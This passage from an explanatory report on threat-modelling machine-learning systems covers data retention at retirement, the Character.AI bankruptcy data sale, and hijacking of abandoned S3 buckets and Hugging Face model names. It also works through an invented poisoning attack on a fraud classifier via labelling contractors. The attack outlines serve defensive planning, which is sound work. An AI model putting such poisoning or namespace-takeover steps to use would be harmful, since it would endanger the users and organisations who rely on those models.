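Deletion can also destroy evidence. NCSC asks teams how long they may need to explain or defend actions they took because of a model's output, and whether logs, weights or training data would be enough. If a bank retires a lending model in 2026 and a rejected applicant complains in 2028, the logs would show what the applicant entered and what the model returned. The bank would need the weights and the code that prepared the inputs to rerun the application with a different age and see whether the output changes. It would need the training data to find out whether the model learned from unfair past decisions.

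All of these can contain personal information, so keeping everything as a precaution keeps the risk that deletion was meant to remove. A team can often keep less. ETSI requires developers to document where public training data came from, because poisoning is usually discovered after training, if at all. The record must include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date. If the classifier's team also keeps each picture's fingerprint, it can check, without keeping the pictures, whether a file later reported as poisoned was among them.

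A dishonest insider can use a system's retirement as an excuse to erase traces of what they did. Someone other than the system's administrators should therefore approve the deletion of logs, after checking for open investigations and lawsuits. Courts can also overrule a deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in copyright cases.

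Some developers want to keep the weights of retired models. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the models' possible interests. Under the NCSC's principle, such an archive needs the same protection as the training data throughout that period. The company's lifetime is also an uncertain limit, because its assets could pass to someone else if it failed.

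### The sale of Character.AI

According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It filed under a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the assets included private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They also included internet addresses, location data and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. Some children had told the service's "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

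Early on, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for nine privacy conditions, but the draft contract omitted all of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million in cash. Rijo reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) that the deal depended on a court order moving the chats without further consent from users, and that the promises about privacy ended when the sale closed. Hong adds that the buyer had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it, and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential.

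By late November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms. California's attorney general said that Character.AI had promised users not to sell their data, but a copy of the company's privacy policy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, allows it to disclose "certain information" in a sale of company assets. A user could read the statement about not selling data as a promise and miss this exception.

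Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a higher bid. The bid was worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company statement of 2 December. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.ai says the buyer will run the platform and receive user data so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories. The terms exclude under-18 users' accounts and data. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

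Excluding minors' accounts answers the most serious objection but may leave gaps. The attorneys general had objected to the sale of any chats that users wrote as minors, and some of those users are now adults. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, so someone who was 17 then may now have an adult account. The sale also includes the company's AI models. If Character.AI trained any of them on minors' chats, excluding the accounts does not remove the chats' influence.

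A bankrupt company can also sell data with identifying details removed. PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026) describes such a sale, which was awaiting court approval in August. Identifying details are harder to remove from conversations because people name themselves and others in the text. To prepare for a possible sale, a team can separate minors' data from the start and delete old chats on a schedule while the business is healthy. It can also ask who would receive each item in the retirement inventory if the company failed.

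### Abandoned storage and reused names

Names are easy to forget when a system is retired, because nothing seems to be left once the files are deleted. Attackers can poison web datasets by buying expired domains that the datasets link to, and cloud storage has the same weakness. Amazon's S3 service keeps files in buckets, and each bucket has a unique name that forms part of its web address. If the owner deletes a bucket, someone else may be able to register the name and answer requests from programs that still use the old address.

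Starting in November 2024, the security company watchTowr registered about 150 abandoned buckets that governments, companies and open-source projects had once used. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* puts the total cost at a little over $400. In two months, the buckets received more than 8 million requests, including some for software updates and unsigned programs. Some requests came from banks and from government and military networks. One project had removed its bucket from its documentation in March 2015, but people were still requesting the bucket's files over nine years later. The social network Houseparty closed in 2021, but its bucket received requests from almost 3,000 internet addresses.

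These figures count requests, not successful attacks. watchTowr did not send back malicious files, and some programs would have rejected a file without a valid signature. Most of the examples involved ordinary software, but a pipeline that downloads a dataset or model from an abandoned bucket has the same weakness. Schneier (2025), in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets*, points out that the original developer can no longer use the bucket to send a fix to the people at risk.

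Someone else can also take over a model's name. On Hugging Face, programs typically request a model by its author's name and its own name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that after an author deleted their account, anyone could register the author's name and upload a different model under the old model name. When an account is simply deleted, users see an error until someone registers the name. A transfer to a new owner is harder to notice because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so everything appears to work until an attacker registers the old name and breaks the redirect.

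The researchers tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, both of which offered models whose original authors had deleted their accounts. They registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing hidden code, and gained access to the environments that ran them. On Google's platform, this was an isolated container with limited scope. They also found thousands of open-source code repositories that referred to model names an attacker could claim. Google now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment, but the researchers said the wider risk remained.

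A team retiring a system can prevent these takeovers by keeping its bucket names and publisher accounts, even if they are empty. If the team logs requests to an empty bucket, it can also see which programs still depend on it and contact their owners. But a team that has dissolved cannot keep names indefinitely. watchTowr did not want to look after its buckets forever either, and Amazon agreed to take most of them and block anyone from registering their names again. Storage companies and model-sharing sites could remove much of the risk by never reissuing a deleted name.

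People who use other teams' models can protect themselves by requesting an exact revision. If a stranger takes over the name and uploads a different model, the requested revision will not be there and the download will fail. The program then has no model to load, so Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a checked copy in storage the team controls.

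## Who should take part in the discussion, and how does it run?

Different people know the facts needed for the source inventory, the access table and the retirement inventory. The engineer who loads the training data may not know that the company promised to delete some customers' records, and the lawyer who wrote the promise may never have seen the pipeline. In a session, these people discuss one sketch together for an hour or two.

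| Participant | What this person knows that the others may not | A question to ask them |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Where each dataset really comes from, which scripts change it and where the copies are | Which step could lose data without an error message? |
| Model developer | How the team trains and tests the model, and which errors the tests would miss | What could change in the data without lowering the test score? |
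| Security engineer | How attackers get in and what they usually want | Which of these accounts would you steal first? |
| Operator | What is actually running, including old servers and accounts | What would you be afraid to switch off? |
| Product owner | What people do with the model's answers and what a mistake costs | Which answers does nobody check? |
| Privacy or legal staff | What the company has promised, and what contracts and the law require | Which of this data should we not have? |
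| Someone who speaks for affected users | How mistakes affect people, and how people really use the product | What happens to someone the model gets wrong? |

In a small team, one person may cover several of these roles. Machine-learning and security knowledge are the hardest to do without. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that projects lacking either kind of knowledge risk producing threat models that are too abstract to act on or too narrow to anticipate how threats will change.

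Real sessions usually include fewer roles. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations. Sessions there typically brought together the developers, the product owner, an architect and a facilitator from the security team. Operators and testers came less often, mostly for lack of time. Two interviewees also wanted incident responders to attend, because they know which weaknesses attackers actually use. The interviews covered software and infrastructure in general, so they don't show how often data scientists attend.

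Privacy staff look for different problems than security staff do. Privacy threat modelling aims to reduce risks to the people who use an application, according to MDN's *Privacy threat modeling*, whereas security threat modelling protects systems and data from attackers. A security engineer might pass over a contractor who reads customers' names while labelling their payments, because the contractor isn't attacking anything, but a privacy officer would ask why the contractor needs the names.

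A model can affect people who never use it, such as a shopkeeper who loses sales because a bank's fraud classifier blocks honest customers. A classroom exercise in the University of Washington's *Multi-Dimensions of Threat Discovery* sets aside five minutes for identifying direct and indirect stakeholders, then seven for ways the system could harm them. If no affected person can attend, a customer-support worker or user researcher can bring records of real complaints. Threat-modelling methods alone may not make up for the absence of affected people, since the three that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried gave limited support for human-centred problems.

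### What the facilitator does

The facilitator keeps the group to its scope and schedule, draws out people who haven't spoken, and makes sure every decision has an owner. Somebody else should explain the system. *Threat Modelling*, internal guidance from the UK's Government Digital Service, assigns the explanation to a member of the team that runs the system. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* also recommends appointing a note-taker, which leaves the facilitator free to listen.

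The people Verreydt and colleagues interviewed said that teams lose interest when a session runs too long, becomes too technical or is dominated by one or two people. The facilitator can counter this by addressing someone by name and asking a specific question. For a quiet operator, "What would you be afraid to switch off?" is easier to answer than "Any comments?"

Discussions also stall when someone proposes a fix for the first threat and the group spends half an hour on it. *Agile Threat Modelling*, a workshop guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, tells facilitators to postpone fixes and risk estimates until the group has finished listing threats.

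People must also feel able to admit that something is wrong. Jarmul argues in *Busting AI Myths and Embracing Realities in Privacy & Security* that if an organisation has no reported incidents, its staff are probably afraid to report them. A facilitator will learn more by asking how a wrong label could get in than by asking who let it in.

Most facilitators come from the security team, and there are seldom enough of them. One of the Dutch interviewees thought that after seeing one session, developers could do all but the "last 5%", which only security experts would notice. That figure is an impression, but if it is roughly right, a trained developer could run routine sessions and a security engineer could read the notes afterwards.

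### A plan for 90 minutes

The plan below adapts Thoughtworks' timings to the questions about data, access and retirement.

| Minutes | What the group does | What it has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The facilitator states the scope and the purpose | One sentence describing what is under discussion |
| 5–20 | An engineer sketches the route from data source to user, and the others correct it | A diagram with trust boundaries |
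| 20–40 | At each point, the group asks where this came from, who can touch it, where it goes next and what will remain at retirement | Facts and "unknowns" written on the diagram |
| 40–60 | At each point, the group asks what could go wrong | One note per threat, stuck where it applies |
| 60–70 | Everyone gets three votes for the most serious threats | A short list |
| 70–87 | The group chooses an action, an owner and a deadline for each threat on the list | Entries for the threat register |
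| 87–90 | Somebody photographs the diagram, and the group sets a review date | A record and an appointment |

Ninety minutes is enough only for a narrow scope, such as "how new labels reach the fraud classifier". A session on a company's entire use of AI would run out of time before the diagram was finished. Tufts University advises reserving at least two hours and drafting the diagram beforehand. Preparation matters because existing diagrams are often wrong. One interviewee told Verreydt and colleagues that the documents teams supplied were almost never up to date, and that correcting them at the start of a session was partly a waste of time. Other interviewees saw a benefit because the session gave teams a reason to update their documents.

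GDS spreads the work over three sessions, one each for finding threats, scoring them and choosing responses. People can add comments between sessions, which helps those who think of things later or dislike speaking in a group. But busy people have to attend three times.

If the group runs out of ideas, the facilitator can read out the STRIDE threat types one by one. Thoughtworks and GDS use STRIDE to prompt ideas and tell teams not to worry about which category a threat belongs to.

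Voting is quick, but it favours threats that many people in the room understand. A user representative with three votes can't outvote six engineers worried about the same server. To correct for this, the group can reserve a place on the short list for the most serious harm to people outside the company, however many votes it gets.

### Questions from Microsoft's list

A group new to machine learning may need more specific prompts than "What could go wrong?" The guidance that Marshall and colleagues wrote for Microsoft contains more than 30 questions, too many for one session, but a facilitator can pick a few that suit the scope:

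- "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?"
- "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?"
- "Can you revoke their access promptly in case of compromise?" (This one is about customers and partners.)
- "What is the impact of your model being copied/stolen?"
- "How would you attack your sources of training data to harm a competitor?"

A good answer to "how would you know?" is an alert, a log or a test. If the answer is "we'd notice", the facilitator should ask who would notice and where they would look. The question about harming a competitor gets engineers to think like attackers without having to criticise their own system first.

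The list dates from November 2019, so it has no questions about prompt injection or about agents that use other software. It also has none about retirement. A team can add two questions: "Who can write the text this model reads?" and "What will be left when we switch this off?"

### A worked example: labels for a fraud classifier

Everything in this example is invented. A payment company's classifier decides which card payments to block. Each week 12 contractors label 24,000 recent payments as genuine or fraudulent, and the classifier retrains on the labels every Sunday. The contractors share the work equally, so each account supplies 2,000 labels, which is

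2,000 / 24,000 ≈ 8.3%

of the week's total.

In the session, the data engineer explains that contractors choose payments from a shared list and that their labels go straight into the training store. The privacy officer points out that the list shows each shop's name. The model developer says the release test uses a sample of the same week's labels. The product owner says nobody reviews payments under £200 that the classifier has approved. The customer-support worker, who speaks for cardholders, says that reports of missed fraud go to the refunds team, and the model developer has never seen one. Then the security engineer asks what a criminal could do with one contractor's password.

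None of these facts is alarming by itself, but together they describe an attack:

1. A criminal sets up an online shop, charges stolen cards there in amounts under £200, and bribes a contractor or steals a password.
2. Whoever is using the contractor's account finds the shop's payments on the list and labels them genuine.
3. On Sunday, the classifier learns that payments to this shop are safe.
4. The release test counts some of the false labels as correct answers, so the new model passes.
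5. The payments go through without review, and the cardholders' complaints never reach the people who could spot the pattern.

The attack would barely affect the overall figures. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, the week's data includes 240 frauds. If 20 of those come from the criminal's shop, mislabelling them all changes only 0.08% of the labels. The discussion can't establish whether 20 false labels a week would mislead this classifier, but the team can test this by putting them into a copy of the data and retraining.

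The group decides that two contractors must label each payment separately, and that a label enters the training store only if they agree. That way, no single account can insert a false label. This doubles the labelling, so each contractor has to handle 4,000 payments a week unless the team labels fewer payments or hires more people.

Two contractors can still collude. If they can choose their own work, they can both pick the same 4,000 payments and control 16.7% of the labels. The risk is lower if the software assigns each payment to a random pair. Twelve people make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 possible pairs, so two particular contractors would share only about 24,000 / 66 ≈ 364 payments a week, or 1.5%. They would share one of the criminal's 20 payments about every three weeks.

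The operator then mentions that two of the contractors know each other's passwords because they cover each other's shifts. Either could supply both labels alone, so the new rule works only if each person has a login that nobody else can use.

Each account now sees a sixth of all payments, twice as many as before. The team also has to decide what to do when two labels for a payment disagree. If it discards those payments, a dishonest contractor can keep a fraud out of the training data just by disagreeing with an honest colleague, so the team sends disagreements to an employee.

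### The threat register

A threat register lists the threats a team has found and what it decided to do about each one. The entries below come from the invented session of 2 March. The scores use GDS's method, which subtracts the difficulty of the attack from the attacker's reward, each rated from 0 to 5.

| Threat | Score | Decision | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account labels a shop's frauds as genuine | 5 − 1 = 4 | Require two matching labels from a random pair; send disagreements to an employee | Data engineer | 1 April |
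| False labels in the release test hide a bad model | 4 − 1 = 3 | Test on frauds that cardholders reported and staff confirmed | Model developer | 1 April |
| Two contractors collude, or one uses both logins | 5 − 3 = 2 | Issue personal security keys; have an employee relabel a monthly sample; accept the remaining risk | Security engineer | 1 May |
| A contractor keeps cardholders' details after leaving | 2 − 1 = 1 | Hide names and card numbers; close accounts on the last day | Privacy officer | 1 April |

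The last entry has the lowest score because the details are worth little to the contractor, but a leak could harm thousands of cardholders. Subtracting difficulty from reward measures how tempting an attack is and leaves out the damage to other people. A team that uses this method should record that damage separately. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends documenting the likelihood of each threat, the severity of its effects and the planned defences.

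Scores can also look more precise than they are. One of the Dutch interviewees expected that developers would still be guessing at risks even with a framework for estimating them. A rough ranking is enough to decide what to do first.

The register should include accepted risks and the name of the person who accepted them. Otherwise, a later reader can't tell whether the team considered collusion and judged the remaining risk tolerable, or never thought of it. The Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model*, last updated in March 2026, shows a longer record for a fictional UK government department. It marks 14 threats on a diagram and lists them in a table by STRIDE type.

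### Husky AI: from 96 threats to nine

The Husky AI demonstration, described in a 2020 post on Embrace The Red, shows one way to shorten a long list of threats. After Microsoft's tool had proposed 96 threats, the author went through the main assets using STRIDE, published details of 19 threats and listed nine to build test attacks for. The nine included searching for pictures that the classifier gets wrong, copying or altering the model file, tampering with the training pictures and hiding malicious code in the notebook.

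The author chose these nine threats because they were interesting to test from a machine-learning point of view, not because they were the most dangerous. They include copying the model, which the author rated a low risk and accepted. The weights would have been public if they hadn't exceeded a website's upload limit. A team protecting a real product would want to start with the threats that could do the most damage.

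The Husky AI entries are a useful pattern for a register. Each one gives the threat, its STRIDE type, the current state of the defences and often a way to test them. The author thought that deleting the training pictures would do little harm because the program could download them again, but suggested an exercise to check whether that would be quick. The author marked another threat, users uploading mislabelled pictures, as not applicable because Husky AI doesn't learn from uploads. A later team could see from that entry what to reconsider if this changed.

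The post describes one person's analysis of a small system, so it can't show what a group would have added. None of the 19 detailed threats concerns retirement, which a session would cover if it followed the data to the end.

### Privacy sessions on a real project

*No Threat, No Sweat* (Wuyts and Barberá, 2021) describes group sessions on a project that used behavioural data to detect and predict fraud. The sessions began with LINDDUN, a privacy checklist with seven threat types. Some resemble STRIDE's, but LINDDUN lists non-repudiation as a threat where STRIDE lists repudiation, because a record that proves what someone did can harm that person. A detailed log of contractors' or customers' actions can therefore reassure the security engineer and worry the privacy officer, which is a good reason to include both in the discussion.

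Participants in the LINDDUN card game take turns discussing a card, but the game didn't cover everything that could go wrong with a machine-learning system. Barberá's adaptation added categories for technical machine-learning problems, machine-learning security, ethics and accessibility, and simplified the pipeline to four stages: design, input, modelling and output. The group met by video call, with slides that presented a scenario followed by a question. One question was whether the model's output was fed back into the model, which is how a wrong decision can become training data for the next version.

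The presenters drew four practical lessons:

- A facilitator has to guide the discussion.
- Sessions should last two hours at most.
- It is harder to give everyone a voice online.
- The question set should not ask the same thing twice.

For remote meetings, GDS suggests a shared digital whiteboard that every participant can use. A facilitator can also give everyone a few minutes to write notes before anyone speaks, so that the people quickest to speak don't set the direction of the discussion.

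Participants liked the sessions. One reported, "We have seen things we had not seen otherwise". The presentation doesn't include the number of participants, the number of threats they found or whether the project became safer, so it is better evidence of how to run a session than of what a session achieves. At the time, the group had no settled way to rank threats or assign owners, and was planning a register. It was still asking whether a privacy officer needed to attend.

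Barberá later published a larger set of prompts called PLOT4AI, which started with 86 threats in 2022 and now has more than 100 (Barberá, 2025, *PLOT4AI 2.0*). At two minutes each, 100 prompts would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which exceeds the two-hour limit. A facilitator therefore has to select the relevant prompts beforehand or spread the full set over several sessions.

### When to repeat the session, and what to keep

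Checking on the agreed actions takes less time than running a new session and should happen more often. Thoughtworks recommends checking after 30 days whether the team has finished the actions. GDS suggests a 90-minute review every two months, with new sessions once a year or when the team plans a major change to the system. The Home Office's *Threat modelling* recommends working "little and often" instead of building a large model at the start.

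Changes should also prompt a session. The UK government's Secure by Design guidance recommends repeating the exercise after any design change that affects security and whenever the team learns of a relevant new threat. For a machine-learning system, that would include a new data source, labelling company or pre-trained model, a decision to learn from users, giving a language model access to another tool, and a sale or planned shutdown. For a fraud classifier, ETSI's guide adds changes to the features it uses, the threshold for flagging a payment, and its table of risky locations. A lower threshold for blocking payments could make it easier for an attacker to get honest customers' payments refused.

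If a model is retrained weekly with the same sources and settings, the group doesn't need to meet each time. The release gate can check each new model, and the group can meet again if the checks show something unexpected.

Most of the Dutch organisations held a session once and rarely returned to it. Their security teams were busy with a backlog of high-risk systems already running, where some design problems were difficult or impossible to fix. Interviewees also described the benefit of starting early. One organisation held a session while choosing a product to buy, and this later prevented a ransomware attack.

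After each session, the team should keep:

- the date, the scope and the names of those who attended
- the diagram, with its trust boundaries and "unknowns"
- the assumptions, such as "contractors can't see card numbers"
- every threat the group raised, including those it rejected, with the reason
- the decisions, owners and deadlines
- the next review date and the changes that would bring it forward

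It is easy to leave the assumptions out of the record, but the team needs them to recognise when a decision no longer holds. If someone later shows card numbers to the contractors, the team can search the record for every decision that relied on those numbers being hidden.

Embrace The Red recommends storing threats in the system where engineers already track bugs, so that teams prioritise them alongside other work instead of leaving them in a report. Access should be limited, because a list of unfixed weaknesses is useful to an attacker. GDS expects a finished diagram to need at least the "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE" marking that the UK government uses for its more sensitive routine information. The access table should therefore also cover the threat register and the diagram.

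### What ETSI and the UK code require

ETSI's European standard on AI security, EN 304 223, requires ("shall") developers and operators to analyse threats and manage the risks to their systems. They must also do threat modelling to deal with any risks that arise when they add or change a setting, at any stage of the system's life. The standard only recommends ("should") that they carry out regular reviews and cover attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning, membership inference and model inversion (working out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs).

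The standard's glossary defines threat modelling as an activity during design and development, but the rule about settings still applies after the product launches. A company that read only the definition might stop threat modelling at launch.

Developers must tell operators about any threat they can't resolve, so operators can include it in their own threat modelling. Operators must then inform users. If the fraud classifier's developer knew that criminals could get payments approved by splitting them into small amounts, the payment company would need to know before deciding which payments to leave unreviewed.

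ETSI requires developers to include their own data custodians when they decide what data a system needs, but it doesn't prescribe a method, a length or a full list of participants for threat-modelling discussions. An informal session can therefore meet the requirement to analyse threats, as long as the team acts on the results and repeats the work when settings change.

ETSI's guide adds detail through examples, including one of a fraud-detection system. It advises covering both the live system and the development environment, and giving high priority to poisoning, backdoors and evasion. It also suggests that a company approve deployment only after someone has completed a threat model, with input from ethics, privacy and legal staff. It exempts small organisations from this approval step and points them to reusable templates instead.

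The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has almost the same wording on threat modelling as ETSI's standard, because it served as the basis for ETSI's work. The code is voluntary and defines "shall" as "a requirement for the voluntary Code". Ignoring the code breaks no law, but a company that skips the "shall" provisions can't honestly claim to follow it. On the page that introduces the code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the government said it would update the code to match ETSI's standard.

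The European standard isn't binding on companies by itself either. National standards bodies, not companies, had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says that the organisation encourages worldwide adoption and that the standard can support the security provisions of the EU's AI Act. It credits experts at two other standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, with developing the standards that will underpin the Act. A customer can still make the ETSI standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. Data-protection law may also apply to the system, whichever standard the company follows.

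Many of the security specialists in the Dutch study were wary of company rules that make threat modelling compulsory. They feared that teams would fill in a form just to satisfy the rule, and one expected people to stop writing problems down. Most of their organisations relied on persuasion and required sessions only for certain sensitive or critical applications. A company that does require sessions can reduce the risk of box-ticking by checking whether the owners finished their actions, not just whether the team completed a form.

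## How well do informal discussions find the threats that matter?

No published study appears to have measured the share of threats to a machine-learning system that people find through informal discussion. But there are studies of what practitioners know about these threats, tests of threat modelling on ordinary software, and collections of real incidents.

### What participants know beforehand

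A group without a threat catalogue relies on what its members already know, which in 2020 was often very little. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Only five organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools, though the paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28. One analyst, who worried mainly about phishing and malware, thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

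The interviewers asked each organisation which of 11 attacks would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, and none chose attacks on the supply chain or on software dependencies. Each could pick only one, so some may have worried about suppliers as well. But many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already hardened against attacks on models. A group that believes this may never ask where its code and pre-trained models came from. Most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare, so a broader sample might have known even less.

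For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Each interview resembled an informal session with one participant, who described a project, sketched its pipeline on a digital whiteboard and discussed where security problems could arise. The interviewers waited until after this discussion to explain evasion, poisoning and membership inference and ask whether these attacks were relevant.

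Five of the 15 interviewees didn't mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers raised them. Seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or ability, and four considered the problem someone else's responsibility. The interviewees understood machine learning, averaging 6.6 correct answers on an eight-question quiz. Most had heard of the common attacks, but only one knew any of them well enough to write down the mathematics.

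Participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. One of them read about backdoors and thought of malicious Python modules instead of hidden behaviour in a model. Two people in a session can therefore agree that "backdoors" are covered while thinking of different things. A facilitator can prevent this by asking what the attacker would do.

Another participant, whose company let users upload images, realised that some users might try to get around the rules but dismissed poisoning because the company hadn't seen much of it. This participant reported no training in security but correctly described model stealing, in which someone could send 100,000 images, collect the results and train a model on them. People can evidently work out some attacks from knowing how their system is used. Asking whether the uploaded images ever reached the training data might have led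 the participant to take poisoning more seriously.

The interviews give some support to following the data through the pipeline, since 11 of the 15 interviewees already described their projects in order or as a flow. The sample is too small to show how common any of these views were elsewhere.

### Unprompted concerns and real experience

A larger survey had similar results. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) collected anonymous answers from 139 practitioners. Before naming any attack, they asked the practitioners about the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI. They sorted the replies by subject, counting some more than once.

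| Subject | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| Data, including leaks, sharing and sensitive records | 52 |
| Ordinary security, such as user access | 35 |
| Attacks on machine learning | 21 |
| Security within the organisation, such as explaining risks to managers | 20 |
| Privacy | 16 |
| Other machine-learning problems, such as changing data | 10 |

Only about one mention in seven concerned attacks on machine learning. Seven replies named poisoning, three named evasion and one named model stealing. Without specific prompts, a group like this would probably spend most of a session on data and access. That suits a discussion that starts with those topics, but it leaves little time for attacks that use only permitted queries.

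The survey also asked whether anyone had circumvented the participants' AI systems, and 24 people (17.3%) said yes. Five described attacks on machine learning, though two of these were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that they were deliberate. Six described data breaches and four other ordinary security failures. The remaining nine replies were too vague to classify.

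In one of the five machine-learning cases, people labelling training data for a partner company felt threatened by automation, so they stalled or sabotaged the work. They didn't need a stolen password or an unusual algorithm to do this. A team could anticipate this threat by asking who can change the labels and why they might want to.

The participants' reasons for dismissing attacks are also useful to a facilitator. The most common reason for considering poisoning irrelevant, given 14 times, was that outsiders couldn't reach the data. But the later survey of 271 practitioners found that such data often comes from public sources, so the group should check the source inventory before it rules out poisoning.

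Forty participants reported knowledge of attacks on machine learning. They were more concerned about these attacks than the others, and their organisations had more safeguards. It is unclear whether knowledge led to concern or concern led people to learn more. Technical and non-technical staff didn't differ significantly in their concern. Inviting people from more job roles to a discussion brings in more facts about the system, but may not bring in anyone who knows how models fail under attack.

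These studies appeared between 2020 and 2022, before many companies connected language models to their documents and tools, and none included questions about prompt injection. Practitioners may know more now, so the figures may not reflect current awareness. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes interviews designed to test whether concern depends on a person's background, and whether time, money and ethics affect the adoption of defences. It cites an earlier study by Boenisch and colleagues, who blamed low awareness on companies putting functionality before security.

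### Threats found and missed in ordinary software

Most measurements of threat modelling come from ordinary software. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, observed 57 master's students applying STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's system. The students worked in teams, with about 50 pages of documentation and around ten days to finish. In the third year of the study, the system also included login and access controls, and the teams drew much larger diagrams.

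| Average result | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Elements in the diagram | 14 | 47 |
| Person-hours per team | 25 | 74 |
| Correct threats per hour of searching | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Share of applicable threats missed | 64% | 69% |

The teams missed far more threats than they invented. Results varied widely between teams using the same method. In the first two years, one team found 53 of 55 applicable threats and another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer did not find significantly more.

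The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that found it harder to list threats tended to find more correct ones. A group's feeling that a session went smoothly is therefore poor evidence that it found every threat.

To measure missed threats, the researchers took the threats in STRIDE's catalogue that applied to the system and checked which ones each team had mentioned. They counted trivial and disastrous threats equally, so a team could miss 64% of the list and still find the threats most likely to harm the publisher. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) points out that an expert's list may also be incomplete. It proposes instead analysing applications deliberately built with known weaknesses and counting how many of those weaknesses the analysis finds.

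The results apply only partly to informal sessions on machine learning. The students used a catalogue, which an informal group doesn't have, so it might miss even more threats. But an informal group includes people who built or run the system under discussion, whereas the students were analysing a stranger's system. The catalogue was also written for ordinary software, so finding every threat in it would be little evidence that a group could find poisoning or membership inference.

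In the third year, before using STRIDE, the four teams wrote rules for who could do what in the publishing system. Their rules covered creating, requesting and updating information, but never deleting it. After the STRIDE analysis, their security requirements were more thorough. The improvement may partly reflect a second look at the same system, and four teams are too few for a firm conclusion. But people can overlook deletion even when asked to think about access, which is another reason to list it separately in the access table.

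### Do diagrams help?

Informal sessions usually start with a sketch, but the benefit of a diagram is hard to demonstrate. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students in two countries to judge a list of real and made-up threats. For students who had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, adding a data-flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they judged the threats, although they considered the data-flow diagram more useful.

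The experiment tested whether people could recognise real threats on a list, not whether they could think of them. It also gives little evidence about how useful a first sketch is to a group that has no other diagram. In a machine-learning session, the sketch also lets the data engineer and the operator discover that they disagree about where the data goes. Nobody in the experiment had to reconcile different accounts of the same system. The result is a reason not to spend an hour perfecting the drawing once everyone agrees on the data's route.

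### Evidence from New York City

In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) studied threat modelling at NYC Cyber Command, which defends New York City's government systems. The 25 participants made up 37% of the command's staff, and none had used a threat-modelling method before. After a one-hour class, each spent up to an hour analysing their own work with the Center of Gravity method.

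The participant first states the organisation's goal and identifies the asset that everything else depends on. They then list what that asset does, what it needs, how each need could fail and who could exploit the failure. Finally, they plan how to defend the asset. The analysis took 37 minutes on average.

The participants proposed 147 defensive measures, an average of about six each. By their own assessment, 33% were new, 31% improved existing defences and 36% were already adequately in place. Two of the organisation's leaders reviewed the plans and judged that 24 of the 25 would probably address the threats identified, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out straight away.

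Within 120 days, measures from these plans had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts and led staff to fix three vulnerabilities in public web servers. The researchers counted only defences that covered the organisation's previous blind spots, which makes the link to the exercise fairly convincing. Thirty days after the training, 20 participants said they used the method regularly.

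This is the best evidence that a short exercise can improve real security, but it doesn't show how many threats the participants missed. There was no comparison group, so another method, or an hour of unstructured discussion, might have done as well. The participants were volunteers, most of them technical staff with years of experience. They analysed systems they knew and could act on the results, which is the part that carries over best to machine learning. But a team without knowledge of attacks on models would have no similar experience.

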